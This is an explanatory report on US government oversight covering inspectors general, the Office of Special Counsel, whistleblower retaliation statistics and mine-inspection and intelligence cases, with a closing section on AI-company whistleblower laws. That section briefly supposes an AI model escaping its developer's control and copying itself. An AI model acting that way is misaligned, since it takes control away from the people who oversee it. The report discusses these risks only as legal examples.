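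Mason may have been right about the scope of that report, but as a general rule, her view of hearsay would exclude much of what an insider can offer. If a doctor says that colleagues have left and patients are waiting, the IG knows where to look and can check staffing records and appointment dates. In this case, the investigators listened to the insiders, but Congress never read what the insiders had said.

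At the Department of Labor, the new IG is Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. Two people told NOTUS that he dismissed the office's head of investigations almost as soon as he arrived. That official had been leading an inquiry into the Labor Secretary, who had served in the House with D'Esposito. The secretary has since left her post, and by August 2026 the office had not published the inquiry's report. D'Esposito's office did not respond to NOTUS's request for comment. In August, he appeared with Trump at a campaign event and told the audience to vote Republican.

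Brian Harrison, the acting IG at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), told staff that Congress had meant an IG to be the Secretary's "strong right arm", and that independence should reduce friction. IGs are supposed to help agency heads, as Harrison said, but they also report to Congress, which learns little from an IG who avoids every quarrel with the Secretary.

Outsiders could at least see that these offices had new leaders and look up where those leaders came from. They might not be able to do this if someone replaced an emulated inspector with an altered copy.

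### Money, staff and access

In September 2025 the administration withheld a fairly small sum that Congress had approved for CIGIE, the council that coordinates IGs. The council furloughed 25 employees and temporarily stopped work. It also runs the websites of 28 IGs' offices, and its acting chair warned Congress that those sites would fail on 1 October, leaving whistleblowers unable to file anonymous complaints through them. The administration released some of the money after members of Congress, including the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, protested.

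Congress has protected the IGs' own budgets better. For fiscal year 2027, Trump proposed cutting funding for IGs in Cabinet departments by an average of 12% from 2024 levels, and by 28% at both Justice and the Interior. Piper notes that Congress has rejected such requests before and has not let average funding fall since 2024.

Staff numbers fell anyway, because the administration can offer buyouts and leave posts empty without Congress's agreement. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average Cabinet department's IG office had 19% fewer staff at the end of May 2026 than in December 2024. The administration had not expected to reach that level until late 2027. Departing staff take their knowledge of the agency with them, and new recruits may need years to rebuild it.

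An agency can also withhold information from an IG. The IG for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told Congress in early 2026 that the department had denied or revoked the office's access to at least eight databases, and that this was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. NOTUS reports that the department delayed or refused more than 20 requests within six months in 2025 and sometimes cited "management preference", a reason not found in the 2016 law on access to records. An IG who is refused access can complain to Congress, as this one did, but has no quick way to compel the agency to grant it.

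### The Peace Corps

Until late 2026, the pressure fell mostly on IGs appointed by the President. The other half, appointed by agency heads, seemed safer. One of them, Joaquin Ferrao of the Peace Corps, left in November 2026.

Greenblatt (2026), in *The Peace Corps Reportedly Didn't Like Its Watchdog's Sexual Assault Report*, summarises reporting by *The Washington Sun*. The office of Ferrao, the Peace Corps watchdog, had sent Congress a report on sexual assault that was not yet published. At a tense meeting, the agency's leaders criticised the report's "tone and substance" and objected to its submission. Ferrao then resigned, "under duress" according to the *Sun*. The leaders then called in his remaining staff. The chief of staff reportedly described the office's oversight as bullying, said that it must stop immediately, and threatened to dismiss anyone who did not comply.

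Greenblatt is not a neutral witness, because he had worked with Ferrao for years and Trump dismissed him as the Interior Department's IG in January 2025. Greenblatt is also relaying a newspaper's account of private meetings, and he says his conclusions depend on that account being accurate.

If the account is accurate, the leaders objected to work that Congress had specifically asked for. A 2011 law increased the Office of Inspector General's (OIG) oversight of how the Peace Corps responds to sexual assault, according to the office's history (Peace Corps OIG, 2025). The same law exempted the office from the "five-year rule", which limits how long most Peace Corps employees can work there, so its staff could stay long enough to learn the subject.

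A resignation also avoids the removal law. An agency head who wants to dismiss an IG must send Congress the reasons 30 days ahead, but an IG who resigns under pressure leaves at once, and no one has to give a reason. Threats to staff are even less visible. An office may keep its IG, budget and access to records but report nothing embarrassing because its auditors are afraid.

Some of that fear already existed at other IG offices. A senior investigations official at the Department of Education's IG office lost her status as a law enforcement officer when she was moved to a technology post. An employee told NOTUS that the office's agents now worried about attracting attention. A senior official at another office said acting leaders were trying to "lay low".

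### Counting the lost work

Jaron León and Chris Piper of the Partnership for Public Service tried to measure the combined effect. They counted the audit and investigative reports listed in the reports that Cabinet departments' IGs must publish every six months, and compared October 2025 to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. The average department's IG issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. Eleven departments' IGs fell below their earlier average for audits and two rose above it. The Education Department's IG issued 66% fewer audit reports.

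The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. Treasury's lost 31% of its staff and issued 55% fewer reports, Education's lost 28% and issued 54% fewer, and HUD's lost 25% and issued 59% fewer. León and Piper suggest that investigations decline first because IGs can mostly choose whether to open them, whereas the law requires some audits.

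These are counts, so a review of a whole department adds no more to the total than a visit to one clinic. They also depend on the definition of an audit. The Partnership published the analysis in July 2026 and revised it in August, partly because of comments on how it had counted the VA's audits.

The August revision also considered government shutdowns, but only as a cause of late six-monthly reports, and a shutdown could have reduced the amount of work too. The longest one began on 1 October 2025 and lasted 43 days, almost a quarter of the half-year the analysts studied. Not every IG's office stopped work, and most audits take longer than six months, so nobody can simply subtract the lost weeks. But the shutdown could account for a large part of a 15% fall. The earlier years may also have been unusually busy because of pandemic spending.

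The loss of staff could also explain much of the fall. An office with a fifth fewer people would probably finish about a fifth fewer audits even if nobody interfered. So while the figures are good evidence that IGs are doing less, they are only weak evidence that IGs have become timid. Timid IGs would leave things out of their reports, as with the missing pages on VA doctors, and counting reports would not reveal those omissions.

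IG offices still publish critical reports. In October 2026 the State Department's IG office, which had no Senate-confirmed head, reported that the government was spending $3.2 million every two weeks on paid leave for employees who had received layoff notices the year before. *Cut first, measure later* (Newhouse 2026) describes this and other findings on the reorganisation of foreign affairs agencies.

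### The case for presidential control

The constitutional argument for letting a President dismiss IGs is also an argument about democracy. IGs can read secret files, summon witnesses and damage careers, but voters cannot remove them. If the President, whom voters can remove, cannot dismiss IGs either, then no elected official is responsible for what IGs do.

A White House spokesperson also defended Trump's nominees to NOTUS as highly qualified and said he was "restoring integrity and transparency" after years of neglect. The administration has made fraud a priority, and some IGs welcome that. At a conference in July 2026, one acting IG called this "the best time" to be in the profession because of the attention to fraud (Newhouse, 2026, *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time"*). Finding fraud has always been central to the job, and a President can reasonably ask IGs to do more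 of it.

Much fraud, however, is committed against an agency by outsiders, such as contractors who bill for work they never did. The Secretary wants to know about that as much as Congress does, and an IG loyal to the Secretary may be very good at finding it. Congress has more trouble learning what the Secretary would prefer to keep quiet. An IG's office could recover a record sum from dishonest contractors and still tell Congress nothing about the department's leaders.

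### Who checks the inspectors

IGs can also misuse their position, and their independence makes this harder to catch. NOTUS reports that Mason held up her office's move for months because she wanted a private bathroom, and that she ordered a personal flag, which one employee said cost more than $1,000. Mason denied asking for the bathroom and said the law required one. These are small matters, but an IG would normally investigate them.

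Complaints against IGs go to CIGIE's Integrity Committee, most of whose members are IGs. When the committee drops a complaint, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the complaint was baseless or the members were reluctant to pursue a colleague. Congress has the same difficulty judging IGs that it has judging the agencies they watch.

A President who has good evidence against an IG can dismiss the IG within a month, without waiting for the committee of the IG's peers. The law only requires him to put the evidence in writing and send it to Congress, which should be easy if the IG really has misbehaved. The emails dismissing IGs in January 2025 did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing.

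A bill with Republican support in the House would abolish CIGIE and move some of its work to the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the President's executive office. If complaints against IGs also went there, the President's staff, rather than other IGs, would judge them, even when the accused IG was investigating the President's appointees.

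## How a whistleblower's disclosure reaches an overseer

An employee who distrusts her agency's inspector general can report wrongdoing outside the agency. For most US federal employees, the main channel is the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency with about 120 staff. OSC also investigates retaliation against employees who report wrongdoing. It is unrelated to the special counsels whom the Justice Department appoints to run sensitive criminal investigations.

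Congress created OSC through a 1978 law and made it independent in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which is still the main law for federal whistleblowers. Congress amended the Act in 2012 because judges had read it too narrowly. For example, one court had held that an employee who confronts a wrongdoer about the misconduct has not disclosed anything.

### What an employee may report, and to whom

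Consider again the engineer who notices copied readings at her bridge-inspection agency. The Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* lists six kinds of wrongdoing that OSC can refer for investigation:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- a serious waste of public money
- misuse of official power
- a substantial and specific danger to people's health or safety
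- censorship of research, analysis or technical information

Copied readings probably break a rule, and they could also hide a danger to the public.

The engineer doesn't have to prove any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that the Act protects her if she reasonably believes her information is evidence of wrongdoing. The test is whether a disinterested observer, knowing what she knew or could easily have found out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Her motive doesn't matter, so the Act protects her even if she has a grudge against her manager. It also protects her if she makes the disclosure orally or repeats something others have already reported.

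A federal whistleblower can tell almost anyone, including her manager or a journalist, as long as no law forbids the disclosure and no executive order makes the information secret. She can take even secret information to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) or an inspector general (IG). Since 1912, federal employees have also had a legal right to give information to Congress.

The Act does not cover employees of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies, some of which have their own rules. It also excludes the courts, most of Congress's staff, and officials in policy-making posts. This last exclusion may soon apply to many more people, because in February 2026 the administration finalised a rule that lets agencies reclassify employees as "policy-influencing". In *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, the Project On Government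 Oversight (POGO) expects the rule to cut tens or hundreds of thousands of people off from OSC. Opponents are challenging the rule in court.

### The agency investigates itself

Once OSC has the engineer's report, it has 45 days (15 until 2017) to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals wrongdoing. This test is stricter than the reasonable belief that protects her from retaliation, so the law can protect her for making a report that nobody investigates.

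If OSC finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it must send the information to the head of the accused agency. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* then requires the agency head to investigate and report back within 60 days, or longer if OSC agrees. The engineer's complaint about the bridge agency therefore goes to the head of that agency, and OSC does not investigate it.

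This is practical because the agency has the records, the specialists and the power to fix the problem, while an office of 120 people could not learn enough about bridges, prisons and mines to investigate them all. But the agency's leaders may have caused the problem, or may look foolish for having missed it. An agency head can hand the investigation to the agency's IG, who should be more independent, but the law does not require it.

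Congress added some checks on what the agency writes. The agency head must sign the report, which has to summarise the evidence, list any apparent violations and describe what the agency has done or plans to do. OSC sends a copy to the whistleblower, who has 15 days to comment. OSC then decides whether the findings "appear reasonable", and it can ask the agency for more. It sends the report to the President and the relevant committees of Congress, along with the whistleblower's comments and its own. If the agency misses the deadline, OSC sends the President and the committees the original disclosure and notes that the agency failed to answer.

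The whistleblower's comments are probably the most useful of these checks. OSC's lawyers can see that a report contradicts itself or skips an allegation, but they may not notice, as the engineer would, that the agency tested the wrong part of a bridge. Her comments go to Congress with the agency's report, so even a committee that knows nothing about bridges learns where the two disagree. However, the whistleblower does not get to see the report if the agency refers evidence of a crime to the Attorney General.

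### How many disclosures get through

Very few disclosures go through this whole process. The figures below come from OSC's annual report and cover fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disclosures | 928 | 1,237 | 1,757 | 2,535 |
| Referred to agency heads | 27 | 19 | 28 | 23 |
| Referrals as a share of new disclosures | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
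| Agency reports sent to the President and Congress | 74 | 70 | 43 | 49 |
| Reports confirming at least part of the allegation | 45 | 44 | 34 | 30 |

The 49 reports that OSC sent on in 2025 mostly came from referrals made in earlier years, because investigations take months or years. The 30 disclosures that agencies confirmed are therefore not a subset of the 23 that OSC referred. Over the four years, OSC sent on 236 reports but made only 97 new referrals. Unless referrals increase, Congress will soon receive far fewer reports.

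The Office of Special Counsel's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification and Performance Budget Goals* gives 23 referrals for 2025 in one table and 27 in another. Even the higher number, which POGO uses, puts the share below 1.1%.

The low share could mean that most disclosures are weak. OSC put its complaint form online in April 2023, and an easier filing process probably attracts more weak reports. Many people who lost their jobs in 2025 may also have reported old grievances as they left. Others may have reported real problems outside OSC's jurisdiction.

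It could also mean that OSC neglects good reports. Disclosures almost tripled in four years, yet referrals stayed between 19 and 28 a year. Referrals would stay in that range if only the weak reports had multiplied, but also if the office could handle only about two dozen cases a year, however many deserved it. The unit that reviews disclosures expects to have ten staff in fiscal 2026. At the 2025 rate, each would receive about five new disclosures a week.

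OSC has also lowered its target for referrals, from 60 in 2024 to 25 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The 2024 target was unrealistic, since OSC made only 28 referrals that year, but a target of 20 gives its staff little reason to look harder. POGO blames political control. Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, and two members of his cabinet have since run the office in an acting capacity. One of them, Doug Collins, also ran the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose employees file more cases with OSC than those of any other agency. But political control cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of disclosures that OSC referred had already fallen by almost half between 2022 and 2024.

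Agencies confirmed at least part of the allegation in about 65% of the reports from these four years. That share is surprisingly high for organisations investigating themselves, and it suggests that the process often works once OSC refers a case. It also suggests that OSC may be too strict, since some of the allegations just below its threshold for referral are probably true as well. An independent reviewer could test this by re-examining a random sample of the disclosures that OSC closed. Congress cannot test it from the reports it receives, because they cover only the cases OSC referred.

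### Uninspected mines in the Pacific

One disclosure that did get through concerned the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the part of the Labor Department that inspects mines. Patrick Barney, an assistant district manager, and Troy Van Wey, a supervisory special investigator, told the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) that MSHA was not inspecting mines in Guam, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, and that officials had listed working mines there as "abandoned" (*OSC Recognizes Two Whistleblowers with 2025 Outstanding Public Servant Awards*, 2025).

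US law requires MSHA to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. MSHA uses a status code in its database to determine how many inspections each mine needs. An "active" surface mine needs two, while a "new mine", where work has not yet begun, and an "abandoned" mine need none.

*Urgent Concerns for Miner Safety and Health* (Hantz, 2024), an alert from the Labor Department's IG office, described how MSHA had used these codes. The agency began recording mines in the three territories in 2015 and entered almost all of them as "new", although it knew many were already working. In 2016 its staff made 63 advisory visits to 33 of the mines and issued about 1,050 notices of hazards, which carried no penalties. A former supervisor who saw some of the mines said conditions were the worst he had seen in 19 years at MSHA. The agency still did not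 start inspections. Over three days in December 2023, staff changed 46 of the 51 mines on the list from "new" to "abandoned" without visiting any of them. MSHA reported completing 100% of its required inspections for fiscal 2023, which ended before that change.

OSC referred the disclosure to the acting Labor Secretary, Julie Su, and her department's IG office investigated it. This was fortunate, because MSHA's own managers had already missed several chances to correct the codes. In March 2024 someone had made the same allegation through MSHA's hotline, which emails reports to dozens of people, including the agency's leaders.

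The IG's office already had part of the evidence before the whistleblowers came forward. In 2023 its auditors found ten "new" mines, all in the Pacific territories, that had reported a total of 1.7 million hours of work. They wrote in their report that October that MSHA had probably overlooked the need to update the status of such mines. After the whistleblowers alleged deliberate falsification, investigators questioned MSHA's staff, and a senior official told them that the agency had decided in 2016 to leave the mines as "new" until it had money to inspect them. The auditors had found the wrong codes on their own, but the office learned that they were deliberate only after insiders came forward.

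The law requires two or four inspections a year and MSHA had made none, so a member of Congress could see the problem without knowing anything about mining. OSC publicly described all 51 mines as active, but Hantz's evidence for that is less complete. Thirteen mines had reported a code showing that they were operating, and inspectors confirmed that the mines they visited in 2016 were working.

The disclosure has done less for the miners so far. In a July 2025 letter to the President, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC, 2025) accepted the findings as reasonable but said it was "troubled by the agency's lack of response". MSHA planned to start inspections only in fiscal 2027 and blamed a lack of money. Government Executive's *Watchdog validates whistleblower allegation that safety agency failed to inspect mines* (2025) quotes the reply of Charles Baldis, who was running OSC day to day. He pointed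 out that Congress uses MSHA's figures to set the agency's budget. If MSHA had admitted it was missing inspections, it could have used the shortfall to ask for more money.

In January 2026 Wayne Palmer, the new head of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), told a House subcommittee that the agency had "completed its mandatory inspections" in 2025, but did not mention the Pacific mines (*Statement of Wayne D. Palmer*, 2026). MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* discloses only in a footnote that the 100% completion figure leaves out the Pacific territories and that inspections there "will be fully implemented in FY 2027". In the same document, MSHA asks Congress to cut its budget by about 10%. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, two and a half years after the IG's office opened its investigation.

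### Urgent concerns in the intelligence agencies

Intelligence staff need a separate route because their evidence is usually secret, and most members of Congress aren't allowed to see it. A 1998 law, which Congress later extended to a new IG for all the intelligence agencies, lets employees take an "urgent concern" to an IG. The IG has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible. If it does, the IG passes it to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies and has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Employees can also contact the committees directly, but they must first tell the Director, through the IG, and follow the Director's instructions for doing so securely.

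In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report President Trump. Colleagues had told the officer that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call on 25 July to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The complaint also alleged that White House staff had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for especially sensitive secrets.

Michael Atkinson, the IG for the intelligence agencies, reviewed the complaint for 14 days. He noted some signs that the officer might favour a rival candidate, but concluded that the complaint was an urgent concern and appeared credible. On 26 August he sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire.

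Maguire did not send it to Congress within seven days. He asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether he had to. The law defined an urgent concern as a serious problem in an intelligence activity for which the Director was responsible. The office replied that a President's conversation with a foreign leader was not such an activity, and that Maguire therefore had no duty to forward the complaint. Nearly 70 IGs later protested that this reading would discourage whistleblowers. The lawyers' point about the wording was fair, but their answer let officials serving under the President withhold a complaint about him that an independent IG had found credible.

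Atkinson could not give the committees the complaint, but on 9 September he wrote to tell them it existed, which was enough for the House Intelligence Committee to subpoena it. Newspapers began to report what the complaint was about. On 25 September the White House published its record of the call and let the committees see the complaint, which became public the next day. Readers could now compare the complaint with the record, so the whistleblower's motives and second-hand sources mattered much less. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Two months later Trump told Congress that he was removing Atkinson, and he complained to reporters that Atkinson had taken a fake report to Congress.

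In 2022 Congress changed the definition of an urgent concern so that it no longer depends on the Director's own responsibilities, and gave IGs sole authority to decide what qualifies. But complaints still have to pass through the Director's office. POGO reports an allegation that Tulsi Gabbard, as Director, delayed a complaint meant for Congress by several months, which she denies. POGO wants Congress to let intelligence staff take such complaints straight to the committees.

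### Dangers that break no law

Both the mine case and the Ukraine complaint involved conduct that people could compare with an existing rule or record. Suppose instead that the bridge engineer believes her agency's formula for metal fatigue does not suit one type of steel. The agency chose the formula lawfully and applies it correctly, so nobody has broken a rule. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an objection to a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes it reveals one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing.

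Her best hope is the category for a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which does not require anyone to have broken a law. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A crack that inspectors can see would probably qualify, but a theory that some bridges will weaken faster than the agency expects might not, even if it is correct. OSC's lawyers would need to understand metal fatigue to judge whether the danger qualifies. If they did refer the report, they would send it to the head of the agency that chose the formula.

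Lawmakers could list the specific dangers that employees may report. Applying a list takes little expertise, but lawmakers can only list dangers they already know about, and they rely on insiders partly to learn about others. A broad category such as "danger to public safety" can also cover dangers they didn't foresee, but then someone has to judge each report on its merits, and that person may understand the subject no better than the lawmakers did.

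### Warnings from AI companies

This problem is acute for employees of AI companies. Most work for private firms, which the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover, and the technology changes faster than legislatures can regulate it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Broad confidentiality agreements also kept them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies. They asked the companies to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They wanted to be free to go public if that failed.

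California met some of these demands with Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or managers within the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

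The definition of catastrophic risk was an attempt to describe the dangers in advance. It covers risks that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A model that gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people might do more harm without ever causing a single incident large enough to count.

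The law also protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are the most likely to understand a danger, but someone else may see it first. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices a model copying itself would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, takes the broader approach. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not set a minimum number of deaths or list the ways AI might cause harm. Officials and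 judges, few of whom know much about AI, would have to decide which dangers are substantial and which responses are appropriate.

The European Union relies more on existing rules. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. The EU's general ban on retaliation against whistleblowers was due to cover these reports from 2 August 2026.

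The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks themselves, so a company that ignores a danger may be breaking the law even if no legislator thought of that danger. This makes a channel limited to breaches closer in scope to the American bill than it sounds. Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it protects employees who report violations. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, an employee can report that as a plain fact, and an official who knows little about AI can check it, but if the framework never mentioned the test, the employee has to persuade the official that the company needed it.

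## Retaliation, rewards and the decision to report

An employee who has found the right channel still has to decide whether to use it. Reporting may gain her very little and end her career, and if she expects that, the overseer will probably hear nothing.

### Weighing the decision

A simple model of her choice is that she reports if

pV + R > q(1 − m)L

The left side is what she expects to gain, where p is the chance that her report leads to a correction, V is the value of that correction to her, and R is her expected reward. The right side is what she expects to lose, where q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes her, L is the loss this would cause her, and m is the share of that loss that legal remedies would restore.

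To use invented numbers, the bridge engineer from the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that her report will get the bridge inspected properly. She would give up $200,000 to see that happen, so pV is $20,000. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that her managers will find out and punish her. That would cost her $500,000 in salary and pension, and she expects to recover a fifth of it. Her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $120,000. This is more than pV and nobody is offering a reward, so she stays silent.

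A 10% chance of a $1.5 million award would reverse her decision, because it adds $150,000 to the left side. Without a reward, a single change would reverse it only if the chance of a correction rose from 10% to more than 60%, the chance of punishment fell from 30% to less than 5%, or the share of her loss that she recovers rose from 20% to about 87%.

Few people make this calculation before they call a hotline. Some report because they could not live with themselves otherwise, even if they expect nothing to change, and the model omits this motive. Others stay silent even when the calculation favours reporting, because they have only one career and cannot spread the risk. The model is still useful for separating the factors a legislature can change, and there is evidence on most of them.

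### How often reporters suffer

The best survey of federal whistleblowers is fairly old. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal and other punishments and also studies the civil service, conducted it in 2010 and published the results in *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). About 42,000 employees responded. About 11% had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year, and 35% of those had not reported it. Among those who reported it, 42.5% said they had been identified as the source. Of those identified, 36.2% said managers had punished or threatened them for reporting.

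Multiplying the last two figures gives about 15 in every 100 reporters, half the risk the engineer assumed. Her expected loss would then be $60,000, still three times her expected gain. But the survey counted reports of many kinds, including telling an immediate supervisor. Only about 5% of the people who had seen wrongdoing reported it to an inspector general (IG), and about 1% to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). Going over a manager's head is probably riskier than mentioning a problem to him.

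The respondents also judged for themselves whether they had suffered reprisal. Half of those who said they had suffered reprisal or threats mentioned a poor performance appraisal, and some of those appraisals may have been fair, which would make reprisal look more common than it was. The survey could also have undercounted reprisal by just as much, because it went only to current employees and so missed most of the people who had lost their jobs for reporting. About 9% of those alleging reprisal or threats said they had been fired, which the Board called odd, since they must have been reinstated or rehired to receive the questionnaire. Only about 400 people alleged reprisal or threats, so the percentages for this group could be off by five points either way.

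Almost two thirds of the group said colleagues or managers had shunned them, which was the most common complaint. The law forbids retaliatory "personnel actions", such as demotions and bad appraisals, but it cannot force people to socialize with a whistleblower.

Fear only partly explains why people stay silent. When the Board asked all its respondents what would encourage them to report, whether the agency would act mattered more than fear of unpleasant consequences, and saving lives mattered more than either punishment or reward. In the model's terms, these employees cared most about p and V. However, people like to give answers that make them look good, and those who have never had to decide whether to report may not know what they would do.

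The Board also asked IGs' offices what they would advise if someone they deeply cared about was thinking of making a disclosure to an IG. Many of the 24 offices that replied would encourage it, but most added a warning about the possible consequences, especially retaliation.

Surveys of federal employees suggest that fear of reprisal can grow quickly. In both 1980 and 1983, 70% of employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it, but the share who blamed fear of reprisal for their silence rose from 20% to 37%. The Congressional Research Service quotes these figures from Senator Carl Levin, who sponsored the Whistleblower Protection Act.

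Confidence now seems low again. The Partnership for Public Service (2026) surveyed federal employees in November and December 2025, and only 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution. The Partnership ran the survey because the Office of Personnel Management had cancelled its own that year. The Partnership's survey had 11,083 respondents, whereas about 500,000 people usually answer the official one, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. Any federal employee could take part, so unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. The Partnership weighted the answers to make them more representative, but weighting cannot fully correct for this. The Partnership also warns against comparing its results with earlier official ones.

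Employees decide whether to report based on the risk they believe they face, so the pessimism of these employees matters even if it is excessive. An agency that has stopped retaliating may receive no reports for years because its staff don't know it has stopped.

### Proving retaliation

Congress designed the test for proving retaliation to favour the employee. She must first show, only on a more-likely-than-not standard, that she made a protected disclosure and that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the agency's action against her. A contributing factor is anything that tended to affect the decision in any way, so it need not have been the main reason, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to retaliate.

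She can often prove this by showing that the manager knew about her report and demoted her soon enough afterwards that a reasonable person could see a connection. Lawyers call this the knowledge/timing test.

The agency can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action if she had never reported anything. It has to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard that requires the judge to firmly believe the claim. Judges consider how strong the agency's stated reasons are, whether the officials involved had a motive to retaliate, and how the agency treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers. If the engineer's manager dismissed her for arriving late, the judge will look at how the agency treated other employees who arrived late.

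Employees hardly ever win, even though this sounds generous. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026) shows how the Board's regional judges ruled on the merits of two kinds of appeal that included a claim of retaliation for a disclosure. In an "individual right of action", the employee has already been to OSC without success, and retaliation is the only issue. In the other kind, she challenges a dismissal or another severe punishment directly and adds retaliation as one of her arguments.

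| Outcome of the retaliation claim | Individual right of action | Direct appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Employee proved retaliation | 6 | 0 |
| Agency would have done the same anyway | 49 | 25 |
| No protected disclosure | 28 | 15 |
| Disclosure was not a contributing factor | 24 | 10 |
| No personnel action | 7 | – |
| Withdrawn or other result | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 57 |

Employees proved retaliation in 6 of 175 cases, or about 3%. The agency's defence matters only once the employee has shown that her disclosure contributed to the decision, so about 80 employees got that far. More surprisingly, agencies then defeated 74 of them, even though Congress set a high standard for that defence.

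This doesn't prove that the judges are too lenient with agencies. The knowledge/timing test is easy to pass, so an employee about to be dismissed for poor work can pass it by reporting something first. Agencies also have a reason to settle the cases they expect to lose. Employees settled 156 of the appeals that raised these claims or closely related ones, while judges found retaliation for a disclosure in six. An employee who directly appeals a dismissal can also win her job back on other grounds.

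The settlements allow a rough guess at m, the share of the loss that remedies restore. About a fifth of 749 appeals ended in a settlement or a finding of retaliation, excluding appeals that judges dismissed so that employees could file them again later. If those employees had recovered everything and the others nothing, m would average about 0.2. That may be too high, because most settlements probably restore less than the whole loss, or too low, because some of the employees who lost had suffered no retaliation and some people with strong cases had already obtained a remedy from OSC. The Board's figures are also uncertain, since its performance report gives 605 individual appeals decided in 2025, while the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) gives 512.

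The law does not cover the loss of a security clearance, one of the most damaging punishments. Courts have repeatedly held that taking away a clearance is not a "personnel action", so the Board cannot review it under the Act. If a job requires a clearance, an agency can suspend the clearance and then dismiss the employee for not having one. A retaliatory investigation doesn't usually count as a personnel action either, though it may if it leads to a serious change in someone's working conditions.

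Appeals have also become slower. The Board needs two members to decide a case, but from 10 April 2025 it had only one, because Trump had dismissed one member and another had left. Its regional judges kept working, but if the losing side asked the full Board to review a ruling, the case had to wait. About 1,037 cases were pending at headquarters by the end of September, and a second member arrived only on 28 October. In the same fiscal year the Board received 20,335 new appeals, about four times the usual number, largely because of mass dismissals.

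### The Special Counsel

Many whistleblowers get a better result without a judge. An employee can complain to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which investigates and then negotiates with the agency. In fiscal 2025 OSC obtained favourable outcomes in 219 cases of reprisal for whistleblowing. One agency's chief financial officer complained to the agency's leaders, the inspector general and Congress, then lost a security clearance and later the job. The settlement included $600,000. Other employees received smaller sums, a new post or the return of leave they had used.

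OSC also received 6,572 new personnel complaints that year, 64% more than the year before. Reprisal cases with a favourable outcome fell from 257 to 219 over the same period, which is a discouraging trend. Dividing 219 by 6,572 would not give a success rate, because the complaints also cover matters such as nepotism and unfair hiring, and some were still open when the year ended.

If an agency refuses to settle, OSC can ask the Board to order a remedy. It did this once in 2025 and not at all in the four years before. An agency that expects OSC to stop at negotiation has less reason to offer much, although OSC may have made so few requests because it settled its strongest cases.

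The Special Counsel also needs some independence from the administration whose managers he or she investigates. Congress set a five-year term for the post and allowed the President to remove the Special Counsel only for cause. On 7 February 2025, less than a year into Hampton Dellinger's term, the White House dismissed him in a short email that gave no reason. He sued, and federal judge Amy Berman Jackson quickly reinstated him while she considered the case.

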